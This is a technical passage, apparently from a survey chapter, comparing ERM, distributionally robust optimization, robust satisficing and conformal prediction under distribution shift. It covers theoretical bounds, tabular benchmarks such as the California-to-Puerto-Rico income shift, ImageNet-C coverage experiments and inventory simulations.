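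With coefficients of 1.8 and −0.9 at deployment, the best DRO and satisficing models had similar errors. But when the user's setting was within 15% of the best one, the mean squared error could reach 0.30 for DRO and 0.125 for robust satisficing. Since both methods can produce the same models, this advantage comes from the scale on which the user chooses the setting, not from a more robust kind of model. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) reports that robust satisficing also generally did better in supervised learning when cross-validation chose the settings, but ordinary cross-validation does not involve a shift.

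Other versions change what the guarantee measures. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) bounds the cumulative shortfall of experiments chosen in sequence. One of its bounds does not depend on the size of the shift, but applies to a weaker measure of shortfall. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) replaces the distance between distributions with the gap between predicted and actual outcomes, and controls how far individual costs exceed the target.

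### ERM, DRO and robust satisficing compared

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare the three methods by their *excess loss* at deployment, which is the model's loss minus the lowest loss any available model could achieve there. They assume that the data lie in a bounded region, that losses lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, and that every model's loss is Lipschitz with the same constant $L$.

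Let $D$ be the order-1 distance between the training and deployment distributions, $k$ the fragility, and $\epsilon$ the amount by which the target exceeds ERM's training loss. Let $\Lambda_r$ be the difference between the worst-case risk and the ordinary risk of the best model for the training distribution. Each bound has a term for the shift and a term for the cost of robustness:

| Method | Shift | Cost of robustness |
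|---|---|---|
| ERM | $LD$ | 0 |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $L\max(0,\,D-r)$ | $\Lambda_r$ |
| Robust satisficing | $kD$ | $\epsilon$ |

All three bounds also include the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the two settings and a sampling error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The earlier analysis by Li, Xu and Zhan had a sampling error of order $n^{-1/d}$ in high dimensions, because it required the empirical distribution to be close to the true one. The newer analysis requires only that average losses under the two distributions be close.

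DRO's shift term is the same $Ls$ as before. Ignoring sampling error, DRO's bound is no higher than ERM's if the radius does not exceed the shift, because $\Lambda_r$ is at most $Lr$. DRO's bound is lower only if the loss of the best training model rises more slowly than $L$ per unit of distance. Robust satisficing's bound is below ERM's if $\epsilon$ is less than $(L-k)D$, so a larger shift justifies a higher target.

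These are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a better model. In an example by Li and colleagues, a learner chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $|1-xz|$. All the training data have $z=1$. ERM chooses $x=1$, and so does DRO for any radius below 1. Robust satisficing with $\epsilon=0.6$ chooses $x=0.4$. The table uses a DRO radius of 0.5 and gives the loss when all the deployment data have a different value of $z$.

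| Value of $z$ at deployment | Actual loss, ERM and DRO | DRO bound | Actual loss, satisficing | Satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At $z=1.5$, DRO has the lower bound but robust satisficing has the lower loss.

Training data alone do not determine the radius or the target, so Li and colleagues ask which method makes better use of partial knowledge about the shift. Suppose the user knows the size of the shift, $D$, but not its direction. The user can set DRO's radius to $D$, which makes its shift term zero, and set robust satisficing's target to ERM's worst-case loss over the same ball. The penalties for robustness are then nearly equal, but robust satisficing still has the shift term $kD$, so DRO does better in this comparison.

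If the user knows the direction of the shift but must guess its size, robust satisficing can do better than DRO. DRO sets its radius to the guessed distance and protects against the worst shift in any direction, whereas robust satisficing sets its target to ERM's loss under the guessed shift. With this target, its cost of robustness is no higher than DRO's, apart from sampling error. Its shift term is also no higher if the guessed distance is at most a fraction $1-k/L$ of the true one, which is 60% when $k=0.4L$. If the guess is too high, DRO's shift term is zero but its cost of robustness is larger, and the theory does not determine which method has the lower total.

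One simulation covered orders for two products, with a higher shortage cost for product 2. Both robust methods, DRO and robust satisficing, used only Gaussian distributions with a shifted mean. When the size of the shift was known, DRO generally did better than robust satisficing over 500 random directions, and robust satisficing was generally worse than ERM.

When the direction was known, the result depended on which product's demand rose. The robust methods stocked more of product 2. If its demand rose and the guess was far too low, both could improve on ERM, and robust satisficing could do better than DRO. If demand rose mainly for product 1, the extra stock was of the wrong product, and robust satisficing quickly got worse as the guess increased.

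In a second simulation, ten stores faced higher demand than in training. Robust satisficing had lower costs than DRO when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high, DRO overstocked heavily if early orders were cheap, but could do better than robust satisficing if they were expensive. The simulations largely agree with the theory, although they concern inventory, not classification.

### Shifts in directions that training never showed

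A radius limits how far the data may move but not which relationships will hold once they have moved. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem in a linear model. In environment $e$,

$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^\star\!\cdot X_e+\xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ varies between environments, while the coefficients $\beta^\star$ and the distribution of the noise stay the same. The shift is independent of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$, but these may be correlated with each other, for instance because a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. Ordinary regression may therefore not recover $\beta^\star$.

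Suppose hospitals predict the depth of a melanoma from its diameter and the patient's age. Typical diameters differ between the training hospitals, so the data show how depth responds to a shift in diameter. Typical ages do not differ, but within each hospital older patients have deeper melanomas, perhaps because of age itself or because they wait longer to see a doctor. The training data fit both explanations, but if the next hospital has older patients and similar delays, depth will rise only under the first.

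The *robust risk* is the highest expected squared error over all shifts up to a given size. It depends on the true age coefficient, so it is only *partially identified*: the training data narrow it to a range of values. Kostin and colleagues therefore minimize the highest robust risk across all coefficients consistent with the training data. They must also assume a limit on the size of $\beta^\star$, since otherwise this highest risk could be infinite.

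If patients are older by $a$, the true mean depth changes by $\beta^\star_{\text{age}}a$ and the prediction by $\beta_{\text{age}}a$. This adds $(\beta^\star_{\text{age}}-\beta_{\text{age}})^2a^2$ to the expected squared error. If the true coefficient may lie anywhere between $-C$ and $C$, the worst case adds

$$(C+|\beta_{\text{age}}|)^2a^2.$$

A coefficient of zero minimizes this penalty but loses whatever age contributes to prediction when there is no shift. Suppose that age has a standard deviation of one decade, is uncorrelated with diameter, and has an ordinary regression coefficient of 0.5 mm per decade, and suppose that $C$ is 1. If the age shift is at most half a decade, the best coefficient is 0.2 mm per decade. If the shift can be about 0.71 decades or more, the best coefficient is zero.

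In the general theorem, the worst-case robust risk is also a sum of the error without a shift, a penalty for departing from the known coefficients in directions that varied during training, and a penalty for using any other direction in which the data may shift. When shifts in unseen directions are large enough, the best model ignores those directions. Its risk still grows with the square of the shift, and no method can prevent this. If shifts occur only in directions that varied during training, the lowest achievable risk levels off as the shifts grow.

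Kostin and colleagues compare their method with *anchor regression*, which guards against stronger versions of the shifts seen in training. In simulations where the data shifted only in directions seen in training, the error of ordinary regression rose steadily with the size of the shift, while the errors of both robust methods levelled off. When the shifts included unseen directions, all three errors kept rising, but the new method's rose much more slowly and stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

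They also predicted the activity of 28 genes, each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data consisted of cells without intervention and cells in which one of the three predictor genes was disabled. The test data included varying proportions of cells in which a different predictor gene was disabled. Anchor regression and a related method performed best when the test data contained no such cells. When it did contain them, both methods did worse than ordinary regression, and the new method's advantage grew with the proportion of these cells. A method that performs best under familiar shifts can therefore do worse than ERM under unfamiliar ones. The theory covers only linear prediction under squared loss, and it assumes that no shift acts directly on the outcome.

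### The size of the shift and the model's sensitivity

The constant $L$ allows for movement in every direction, including directions in which the data may never shift. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) derives a more specific bound for a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. The bound assumes that some directions of the feature space are *stable*, meaning the probability of each label given the stable features is the same in every environment. The relation between labels and the other, *unstable* directions can change.

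For logistic loss and a classifier with weights $w$, they show that

$$\text{deployment risk}\;\le\;\text{training risk}+C(w)+\rho\,\|w_{\text{unstable}}\|.$$

The term $C(w)$ is the change in risk from a different distribution of the stable features. In the last term, $\rho$ limits the root-mean-square shift in any unstable direction, and $\|w_{\text{unstable}}\|$ measures how strongly the classifier uses those directions. The two multiply because moving a feature vector by $\Delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\Delta$, and logistic loss changes by no more than the score does. Zheng and colleagues' bound on the effect of drift has a similar form, with the inverse of class separation in place of the weights.

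Suppose diameter is stable, brightness is unstable, and $\rho$ is 0.3. With weights of 3 on diameter and 4 on brightness, the last term is 1.2. Reducing the weight on brightness to 0.5 lowers it to 0.15. A bound based on the whole weight vector would fall only from 1.5 to 0.91, because it also allows for shifts in diameter. Training cannot change $\rho$, but it can reduce the model's sensitivity to brightness even if $\rho$ is unknown. The bound still holds only if the labelling rule for the stable features stays the same, so it does not cover a hospital with a different threshold for "malignant".

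To find the unstable directions, Bai and colleagues use pairs of images that differ only in something the classifier should ignore, such as the same bird on two backgrounds. They compute the difference between the two feature vectors in each pair, find the directions in which these differences are largest, and remove those directions before training. On a version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1% for ERM, but only from 79.8% to 81.9% for group DRO, which already used group labels.

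The UrbanCars experiment shows what happens when the pairs miss a direction. In the training images, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. The experiment used 256 pairs that varied only the background, only the object, or the background in half the pairs and the object in the other half.

| Accuracy | Background no longer matches | Object no longer matches | Worst group |
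|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without pairs | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| Background pairs | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| Object pairs | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| Half of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

With background pairs alone, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.4% when the object no longer matched the car, probably because the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background. Bai and colleagues also prove that if a classifier still uses even one unstable direction, a large enough shift in that direction can make its loss arbitrarily high.

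## Measured performance under shifts outside the set

In many of the experiments so far, researchers tested their models on shifts that the uncertainty set allowed. When the test data come from a new place or time instead, DRO has often done no better than ordinary training (ERM). Two early image benchmarks showed this. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and others, 2021) includes tissue slides from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new cameras. DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) holds out one image style or location at a time and tunes every method with the same effort. On these shifts, group DRO did not outperform well-tuned ERM. Slides that a new hospital stains differently are not a mixture of the training groups, so they lie outside group DRO's uncertainty set.

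*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) warns that an uncertainty set that is too narrow misses real variation, while one that is too broad makes the model overly cautious. A set of any size can also allow the wrong kind of change. Increasing the radius helps if the set was too small, does harm if the model was already too cautious, and may do nothing if the set leaves out the change that occurs.

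### When the labelling rule changes

The most detailed evidence on the kind of shift comes from tabular data on people, accidents and taxi rides. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on data from one US state, city or year and tested them on data from another. The tasks included predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 and whether a taxi ride takes at least 30 minutes.

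To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the input distributions in training and deployment, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ in each. The method compares the two losses on a shared distribution $S$, whose density is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $P$ and $Q$. This puts most weight on inputs that are common in both places. The total change in loss then splits into three parts:

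$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs change}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_P]}_{\text{labelling rule changes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs change}}.$$

Suppose a model's only input is whether a patient is over 60. In training, 20% of patients are over 60, and the model errs on 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. At a new clinic, 80% are over 60, and the error rates are 15% and 25%. The overall error rises from 12% to 23%. The shared distribution has equal numbers of younger and older patients, so the model's error on it is 15% at the training error rates and 20% at the clinic's. Of the 11-point rise, 5 points come from the change in the labelling rule and 6 from the change in patients: 3 between training and the shared distribution, and 3 between the shared distribution and the clinic.

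The table shows the result for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, under seven shifts. The last column gives the R² between accuracy in the old and new settings, across many models. A value of 1 means one predicts the other perfectly.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost | Share from the labelling rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
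| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

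The researchers constructed the last shift by changing the proportions of age groups within California, because they found few natural shifts in which the inputs changed more than the labelling rule. They report 169 pairs of training and test settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction), changes in the labelling rule accounted for over half of the loss. These percentages describe only shifts that reduced accuracy substantially, so they may not hold for all shifts.

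Widely used tabular benchmarks mostly did not include such changes. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group in each of five benchmarks and tested it on the smallest, its error was only slightly higher than that of the best model for the smallest group.

A labelling rule can change because the data leave out something that affects the outcome. Comparing California with Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found that the rule for income differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. They suspected that language mattered in these jobs, so they added each person's English proficiency to the inputs. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, while accuracy in California hardly changed. The same addition brought no significant improvement for South Dakota.

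An uncertainty set that changes only the inputs cannot represent the shift from California to Puerto Rico. A set that reweights whole records can represent at least part of it, by giving more weight to managers with low incomes. But that set also contains many other reweightings of the same size, and DRO trains the model against the worst of them.

### Robust methods and tree ensembles on the same data

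Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods on the seven shifts. For each shift, they tried 200 configurations of each method and kept the one that did best on held-out data from the training setting. Five of the methods were forms of DRO: CVaR and chi-squared sets, a version of each that is less sensitive to outliers, and group DRO.

DRO was competitive on taxi rides, moving home and the constructed age shift, but did worse on the other four. Tree ensembles were competitive on six of the seven. However, they lost about as much accuracy between settings as other methods did, so their advantage may come from fitting the training data better. All the DRO methods trained neural networks, so a DRO method can lose to XGBoost because of its uncertainty set or because a neural network suits the data less well.

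Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* (2024) presents an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that helps to separate these effects. The analysis related accuracy in the new setting to the type of model, the distance and radius that define the set, how settings were chosen, and the kind of shift. The type of model mattered most. The choice of set helped for some outcomes and hurt for others, and DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2026), the latest version of Liu and colleagues' study, extends the comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs of settings and 45 methods. It also finds that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its tuning matter more than the set or radius.

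### Worst-case distributions that match no real place

DRO's worst-case distribution can be a poor model of any real state. To test this, researchers trained tree ensembles on data reweighted to match the worst case found by Kullback-Leibler DRO. On the health insurance task, accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but overall accuracy fell considerably. The reweighted data evidently resembled some difficult states more than it resembled most of the others. This evidence is indirect because the test measured the effect of training on the worst case, not the distance between the worst case and each state.

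A narrower set might avoid the problem by allowing only certain variables to change. For the age shift, Namkoong and colleagues allowed changes only in the inputs that differed most between age groups. For the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, they let the labelling rule vary with selected inputs, because the relation between income and insurance had changed most. In both cases, accuracy depended heavily on which variables they selected. They needed labelled data from both states to identify income as the important variable, and practitioners often lack such data before deployment.

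### How accuracy falls with distance

In the next two experiments, the meaning of each label stays fixed and only the images change, so the size of the shift matters more. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, measured how quickly accuracy falls as images move away from the training data. They used a generative model that turns a vector of random noise into a realistic image, and sampled the vectors for training and test images from two partly different regions. In one version, both regions were halves of a sphere, and rotating the test half reduced the overlap. They could therefore create sets of images resembling CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with any amount of shift.

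They measured distance in the images as well, by averaging the distance from each test image to its nearest training image:

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i\, d(x_j,x_i).$$

The average distance from a test image to its nearest training image is never larger than the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the two datasets, because any transport plan must move each test image at least as far as its nearest training image. It can be much smaller. If a new dataset only repeats training images, some more often than others, the average is zero but the Wasserstein distance is not.

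For many common networks, accuracy fell roughly linearly as this distance grew. The decline was clear even when people could hardly see the difference between the images, so even small shifts did harm. The linear trend resembles the Lipschitz bounds, but its measured slope describes typical behaviour under one kind of shift and does not limit the loss under another.

Wen and Yang's electricity tests showed that distance is less reliable for comparing different kinds of shift. Friedman and Chowers also found that, of their three kinds of shift, making the noise vectors more variable tended to reduce accuracy the most.

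Training on randomly altered copies of the images made accuracy fall more slowly, but it still dropped by around 10 points under the shift. Doubling the number of training images from the same region barely changed robustness, as expected if extra data reduce only the sampling error. The experiments used ordinary classifiers, so they do not show whether DRO would have slowed the fall in accuracy.

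### Image corruption beyond the budget

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested shifts larger than the uncertainty set allows. They left an existing classifier unchanged and used uncertainty sets to decide how many labels it should return for each image, so that the list contains the right label at least 90% of the time. The share of lists that contain the right label is their *coverage*.

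The basic method, *split conformal prediction*, works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 images with known labels and give each a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label.
2. Set a threshold at about the 90th percentile of these scores.
3. For a new image, return every label whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold.

If new images come from the same distribution, the list contains the right label about 90% of the time on average. But an unlucky sample of 1,000 images can give a threshold that is too low. Long and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, that at least 90% of samples of this size should give coverage of 90% or more.

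Their main uncertainty set has two budgets. Every score may change by up to $\eta$, and a fraction $\rho$ of the scores may change by any amount. The robust threshold uses a percentile that is higher by $\rho$ and then adds $\eta$. Conformal prediction and Wasserstein DRO differ in how they allow for sampling error. The conformal method raises the percentile by a further 3.4 points, while DRO adds a fixed amount to the threshold, here 0.02. With $\eta=0.002$ and $\rho=0.02$, the thresholds are

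$$\text{conformal: } q_{95.4\%}+0.002,\qquad \text{DRO: } q_{92\%}+0.022,$$

where $q$ is a percentile of the 1,000 scores.

The test used ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, blur or fog to photographs at five levels of severity. The 1,000 calibration images were clean and the 49,000 test images were corrupted. The researchers chose the budgets so that a simpler robust method, designed only for 90% coverage on average, would reach that figure at the mildest level. Levels 2 to 5 therefore test shifts larger than the one used for tuning. The table shows results for the mildest motion blur across 200 samples of calibration images. The methods in the last two rows allow only a bounded change in every score, with $\eta=0.008$.

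| Method | Average coverage | Samples with at least 90% coverage | Median number of labels | Samples that return all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, no allowance for shift | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Robust conformal, average coverage only | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Robust conformal, stricter goal | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein DRO with both budgets | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |
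| Robust conformal, bounded changes only | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3.0% |
| Wasserstein DRO, bounded changes only | 91.8% | 73.0% | 2.7 | 3.5% |

At this level, allowing for the shift restores coverage but makes the lists longer. DRO with both budgets seems to do almost as well as robust conformal prediction, but in a third of the samples it returns every label, which is useless. This happens whenever the 92nd percentile of the scores exceeds 0.978, because adding 0.022 then raises the threshold above 1.

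All the methods got worse as the corruption grew. Under Gaussian noise, the average coverage of split conformal prediction fell from 87% at level 1 to 50% at level 5. Robust conformal prediction with the stricter goal met that goal for all three kinds of corruption at levels 1 and 2, but not reliably at higher levels. DRO with both budgets declined most slowly, and about 40% of its samples still reached 90% coverage at level 5.

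This apparent resilience comes mostly from lists that are useless because they contain all 1,000 labels. The threshold depends only on the clean images, so about a third of DRO's samples return such lists at every level of corruption. Their coverage is always 100%, which accounts for most of the 40%.

A larger budget could not have solved the problem at level 5. With $\eta$ still at 0.002, $\rho$ would have to be around 0.4 to account for a fall in coverage from 90% to 50% at the same threshold. But if more than 10% of the scores may change by any amount, those scores could all rise above any threshold below 1, and only the full list of labels guarantees 90% coverage. Increasing $\eta$ instead makes the lists grow steeply, because many labels have very low probabilities and a slightly higher threshold lets in many more of them.

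### The cost of excessive caution

The same method can be too cautious even without a shift. When Long and colleagues calibrated and tested on clean ImageNet photographs, DRO with a radius of 0.03 and one of the conformal methods had nearly the same average coverage, 93.5% and 93.4%. The conformal method returned 2.7 labels on average. DRO returned 3.0 labels in most samples but all 1,000 labels in 6% of them, which raised its overall average to 63.1.

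An experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a similar result. The model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and each method returned a list of possible answers. With a radius of 0.002, DRO just missed the stricter goal, reaching 90% coverage in 88.7% of samples. With a radius of 0.003, it reached 90% coverage in 95.5% of samples and met the goal, but it returned all four options in 16% of samples. A conformal method reached 90% coverage in every sample with an average of two options. The calibration and test questions came from the same pool, so this experiment shows the drawback of a radius but not its benefit under a shift.

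The problem comes from combining a fixed radius with scores that cannot exceed 1. In another test, Long and colleagues predicted a vehicle's position six seconds ahead and returned a circle around the predicted position. A circle can always grow a little and still be useful. DRO with both budgets gave the smallest circles of all the methods that allowed for a shift.

Optimizing for the worst case can also reduce accuracy when the uncertainty set suits the shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular datasets whose subpopulation proportions change, a shift that reweighting can represent. The methods did not use labels for each record's subpopulation.

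| Average over five datasets | Mean score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Chi-squared DRO raised the worst score by 3.1 points over the ordinary neural network and lowered the mean by 2.1. Its worst score was only 1.8 points higher than XGBoost's. Kullback-Leibler DRO did worse than ERM on both measures, but its results varied widely between datasets. It raised the worst score from 50.1 to 59.7 on the Shoppers dataset and lowered it from 28.5 to 19.4 on the Default dataset.

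*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) reports a similar loss of accuracy on 15 classification tasks, each with its own shift. Robust methods could narrow the gap between accuracy in the old and new settings, but lowered accuracy in the old one. A narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement. A model that falls from 74% to 68% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 82% to 72%, but it is less accurate in both settings.

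The overstocking in Li and colleagues' simulation of ten stores shows how the cost builds up. Advance orders cost 5 per unit and emergency orders cost 30. DRO soon led to such large advance orders that the stores needed almost no emergency orders or transfers between stores. After that, assuming an even larger rise in demand could save almost nothing more.

### Telling the causes apart

A small labelled sample from the new setting can help show why a robust model fails. The practitioner trains the model with several radii and compares the results on this sample. If a larger radius does better than the chosen one, the set was too small, and if a smaller radius does better, the model was too cautious. If no radius improves on ERM with the same type of model, the set probably allows the wrong kind of change. With different types of model, the comparison could simply show that trees suit the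 data better than neural networks.

In a similar test of the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings using labelled data from Puerto Rico instead of California, and DRO improved markedly. The candidates therefore included better DRO models that validation in California had not selected. Choosing settings by performance on the worst subgroup in California, or by the smallest performance gap between subgroups, did not help much. Tree ensembles also improved when their settings were chosen with Puerto Rico data, so the gain was not specific to DRO.

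The same data can also go directly into training. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the California data. Accuracy improved more when the examples came from the college-educated occupations where the labelling rule had changed most than when they were chosen at random. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) also adapts models to the new labelling rule, using a large language model to represent each record.
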